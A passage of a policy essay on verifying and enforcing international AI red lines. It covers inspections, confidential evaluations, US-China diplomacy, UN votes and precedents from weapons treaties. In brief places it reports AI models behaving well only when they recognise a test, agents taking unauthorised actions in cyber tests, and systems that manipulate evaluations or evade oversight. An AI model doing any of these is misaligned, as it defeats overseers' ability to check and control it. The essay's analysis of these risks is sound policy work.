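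Human control is especially hard to verify. A record that an officer approved a strike looks the same whether the officer studied the target for ten minutes or approved everything the system recommended. Inspectors could ask how long officers take and how often they refuse, or run an exercise with deliberately bad recommendations to see whether anyone rejects them. These checks would expose the worst rubber-stamping, but officers who are careful in an exercise might not be careful in a war, when they have seconds to decide. States are also unlikely to show rivals how their weapons work, and the Oxford Martin School report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) still think states could ban some military uses, provided the terms are clear and states can check compliance.

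Evaluations examine behaviour more directly, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Inspectors would have to rely on tests even to enforce the Beijing ban on systems that mislead regulators. Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests, according to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Those results are evidence of a problem, but a clean result could mean either that the model was safe or that it knew it was being tested. Inspectors can make tests resemble ordinary use and confirm that the model they test is the one the company deploys. Neither step is conclusive, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is too young to verify many important properties.

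### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two countries discussed inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

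Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, takes two lessons from the dispute. One is that each number was a political judgement, not a scientific finding, about how much doubt a government could accept. Opponents of a ban could always point to some remaining way to cheat. The same would happen with a compute threshold, since someone has to decide how large a hidden training run the verification system must be able to detect, and how quickly.

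The second lesson is that inspections are also opportunities to spy. Daley relies on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. This transparency-security trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. A large data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the military at once. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below the limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites matter most in a war.

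Better technology may ease the trade-off, because satellites and automated analysis can replace some visits, but Daley argues that it can also worsen it. Better analysis gets more out of the same data, so a series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The other side can also store the reports and study them later with stronger AI. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

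This is a plausible account of how talks might fail, though there is no AI treaty to test it on. It also assumes that closer checks expose secrets at least as fast as they add reassurance, and the nuclear record suggests that this need not happen. Washington and Moscow eventually accepted inspections of their missiles and told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed.

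### Confidential checks and resident evaluators

The most promising response to the trade-off is to let inspectors learn the answer to a question without seeing the data behind it. Lawfare, an American national security publication, describes how one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is valid without revealing the data. An inspector could then confirm that a model had passed a test without getting a copy of the model.

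*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies this to a data centre. Network taps record the traffic, and the operator commits to the records in advance so that it cannot rewrite them later. Inspectors choose random samples, and computers with no connection to the outside world check them. Only limited information about the result gets out. Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret.

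These methods would considerably weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection if they worked against a hostile state, but nobody has shown that they do. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not settle the question for a whole treaty. A cryptographic proof also covers only its input data, so it cannot reveal a hidden cluster or improve a poor test.

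Companies have begun to try a less technical solution by letting trusted outsiders see the secrets and publish only their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

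The arrangements show that a leading developer can give outside evaluators access and keep operating. They are much weaker evidence that rival states could check each other's compliance. Both companies invited their evaluators and can keep evidence out of the published reports, as Anthropic did with METR's report in October. The Chinese government would also have to trust METR's judgement, and the US government would have to trust METR's counterpart in China.

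A treaty would also need audits that rely less on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, with the first as a baseline for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The fourth and highest includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for active deception. Rival countries would want this level, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the scale's creators consider the highest levels not yet feasible.

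Governments could start testing the methods before they agree on any ban. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI and recommends short rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

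## Would rival powers agree, and could a ban be enforced?

Joint testing would show the United States and China how well each could monitor the other, but it would not give either a reason to hold back. A government that pauses while its rival carries on may lose an economic and military lead, and if AI speeds up AI research, it may never catch up. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. China, too, would have good reason to defect if it believed American laboratories were secretly pressing ahead.

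### When restraint pays

A simple game makes the condition more exact. Suppose each government can hold back or race, and one of them scores the possible results like this (the numbers are invented): 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing alone scores less than mutual restraint because the winner has to live with an AI system it may not control. If p is the government's confidence that its rival will hold back, it should hold back too when:

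10p ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

Verification can raise p. It also gives early warning, so a government that is holding back alone loses less. If early warning raises the worst score from 0 to 2, the confidence needed falls to one half.

Now suppose the government thinks a lead would be both safe and decisive, and scores racing alone at 12. Racing is then the better choice even if p = 1, so inspections that proved the rival was holding back would not persuade the government to do the same. Penalties could still change the result. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat and the penalty takes 6 off its score, racing alone is worth 12 − 3 = 9 on average, and a government at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back should hold back too. But someone has to be able to impose the penalty. The usual penalty between rivals is to start racing again, which comes too late if the cheat's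 lead is already decisive.

Which scores are right probably depends on the red line. Governments seem to gain nothing from a system that escapes its developers, so the first set seems plausible for loss of control. On cyberattack and military planning, officials talk as if the second set were right. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

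### What Washington and Beijing have said

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the United States and China have come to a shared red line, and it resembles the first example on the Global Call's list. But the affirmation is only a sentence in the accounts of a meeting. It doesn't define control or specify whether AI may assess a warning of attack or suggest targets. Neither country can check the other's command system.

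The next administration was much less supportive of global institutions. In September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. That seems to exclude the independent treaty body the Call's organisers want, though it does not rule out a deal between governments. The deals since then have mostly been small ones with China.

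On 24 September 2026, just before hosting Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Two days later, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could be useful in a crisis, but it doesn't prohibit anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

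Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said a day later that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He applied this to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major" operations, a much smaller category. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, but mentions neither minimum guardrails nor military decisions.

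If Bessent's version is accurate, the two strongest military powers accept the principle behind a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But "involved" is a weak word, because it would cover an officer who approves every strike without scrutiny. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that could stifle AI, and that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

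### Votes at the United Nations

In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The delegations have not agreed on what to forbid.

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while the Russian paper Век gives 42 in *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and contains no red line. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural,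 and the EU complained that the text pre-empted a separate UN process. The vote is therefore poor evidence that 57 countries oppose AI bans, but it does show that governments are badly split even over who should hold the discussion.

Autonomous weapons are a better test, because states have debated limits on them for 13 years. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations. A 2025 resolution passed by 164 to 6, according to the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support held up in October 2026, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows. But a yes vote did not commit any state to treaty talks. The 2025 resolution asked states to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according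 to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. In November 2026, seven states proposed opening negotiations. After a week in Geneva, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the word "negotiate" was deliberately avoided, and Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

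As of early December 2026, no international red lines are in operation, so governments have not met the Global Call's end-of-year goal. The campaign's roadmap required only that the Assembly invite negotiations on red lines or that a group of ministers launch treaty talks, and neither has happened. The closest governments have come is the September call by 21 countries for mandatory testing. With less than four weeks left, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

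### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Advocates of red lines often cite weapons treaties, which show that rivals can outlaw things they are able to build. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the closest match for dual-use AI because it bans by purpose. States may hold germs and toxins only in the types and quantities that peaceful work, such as vaccine research, can justify. Banning by purpose avoids lists that go out of date, but finding anthrax does not by itself prove a violation, because the same flask can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another.

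The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not demand access. Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992, after scientists had started to defect. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. The programme is a problem for proposals to rely on whistleblowers, because so many people kept quiet about it for well over a decade. However, a police state had means of silencing people that an American AI company lacks.

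From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. The treaty's support office still has only a handful of staff. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on strengthening the treaty, including whether an international agency for biological safety was feasible. In 2025 Trump promised an AI system to help verify compliance with the treaty.

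An AI ban could be defined by purpose, as the ban on biological weapons is, and it could carry a similar stigma. Hardly any government now defends biological weapons in public. But restraint would be harder for governments to accept with AI, because none regards advanced AI as something its army can do without. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because its generals had little use for them and it had nuclear weapons.

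### Chemical weapons: inspectors and their limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it includes lists of chemicals that inspectors use to decide where to look. Its inspectorate visits military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, members had eliminated all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. The convention is the best precedent for an AI inspectorate because it shows that an industry can accept routine visits from foreign inspectors without losing trade secrets or customers.

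"Declared" is an important qualification. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. The inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out more chemical attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Destruction is also a poor model for AI. Burning a tonne of nerve agent eliminates it, but a government that deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors may still have another copy.

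### Nuclear weapons: detection without a remedy

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The checks worked in North Korea, where inspectors found discrepancies in the country's plutonium declaration in 1992. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of UN sanctions have not disarmed it.

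The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if its supreme interests are at risk. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be dangerously lenient, because a state with the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could finish three of its large training runs between giving notice and leaving.

The limits that the two largest nuclear powers accepted for themselves have also expired. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risk but made no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes.

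The nuclear record still supports controlling a scarce input, such as chips. It also shows that rivals can limit themselves for decades when each fears the other's weapons more than it values building more of its own. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five existing nuclear powers, while the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to restrain the leading AI powers themselves.

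### Who could punish a major power?

A ban on AI behaviours would rely first on national law, since each government can fine or shut down its own developers. Other penalties would have to come from outside the country.

| Measure | Who could apply it to the United States or China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National law and licences | Its own government | The government may be the violator |
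| Market access | The EU or another large group of customers | Does not reach military or in-house systems |
| Chip supply | The US and its allies against China; Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, in theory, against the US | China is building substitutes; the suppliers depend on American protection |
| Sanctions | A coalition of willing states | Both countries can veto UN sanctions and retaliate against others |
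| Reciprocal withdrawal | The other major power | Ends the ban it is meant to protect |

Chip restrictions are the strongest of these tools against China, but the United States has already used much of that leverage. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, a second-tier model, and that in mid-November Washington also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Because a threat to cut off chips works best on a country that is still getting them, Washington would have to offer China more chips in return for complying with a ban, which would undercut its policy of keeping China behind.

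China also has leverage. It restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs, and BigGo Finance describes that dispute as still unresolved in November. Each country can therefore hurt the other, which might deter cheating, but an ambiguous inspection report might equally start a trade war.

Conditions on market access work better on companies than on states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a dispute over how much European rules matter outside Europe. On one view, they change little elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and do the stricter paperwork only for Europe. Others reply that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that building one safe model is cheaper than building two. The second view is more encouraging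 for red lines on behaviour, but on either view market rules would not help with a model that a laboratory or an army keeps for its own use.

A country can respond to another's treaty violation by withdrawing, without anyone's permission. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and the treaty no longer restrains either country. The threat to withdraw can preserve a treaty while both sides prefer it to a race, but it won't deter a government that wants to race.

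### A pact without trust

Wagman accepts most of this. She doesn't expect Washington and Beijing to agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI, and her proposal would leave those out. She expects them to agree only on preventing catastrophe, because neither benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, build their own successors, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber disaster. In the earlier game's terms, she is looking for the cases where racing alone scores 8.

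The two governments would agree on warning signs in advance. These might include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or stop before anyone reached it. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the rational choice.

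This is the most realistic of the proposals for a deal between the two powers, but it is weaker than a red line. It would apply a temporary brake when warning signs appear, whereas the Call wants a standing ban. The warning signs are less objective than they sound. The jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 would count as rapid growth by any standard, but people would argue about whether safeguards had kept up. Most of the evidence would come from inside the laboratories.

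The penalties are the harder part. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The Task Force has no treaty or police, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks everywhere then treat those countries' money with suspicion. A similar body for AI could list countries that refuse inspection, and chip makers, insurers and cloud companies could act on the list. But the Task Force has had much more success with small financial centres than with great powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but through 2025 it had not blacklisted Russia, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

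Middle powers could begin without the United States and China. Deen reports that if the Geneva talks stay blocked, supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty may negotiate one elsewhere, as states did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty that only some states join can still stigmatise a weapon and restrain its members, but it is fragile when a threatening neighbour stays out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all left the treaty against anti-personnel mines.

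This route is close to useless for a red line on self-improvement, because *Mapping* defines an AI middle power as one with no frontier developer to restrain. The paper finds that these countries have done little with the powers they have. Only 22% of the provisions it mapped are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires a model developer to evaluate its models. It cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development and focus on how people use AI. *Mapping* offers a more hopeful view, suggesting that they can set up systems to support a future treaty, such as testing bodies and incident reporting. That would shorten the delay if Washington and Beijing ever agreed.

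The experts at the Athens Roundtable thought any universal red line on loss of control would require coordination between the United States and China, which would be hard to secure in the current climate. The Future Society recorded a more gradual recommendation there, in which regulators would start by measuring whether companies keep to the limits in their own safety policies. Countries could then align those measurements before negotiating a treaty. Starting with measurement is sensible because it requires no new definitions and no consent from a rival. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so a government would eventually have to put the limits into law.
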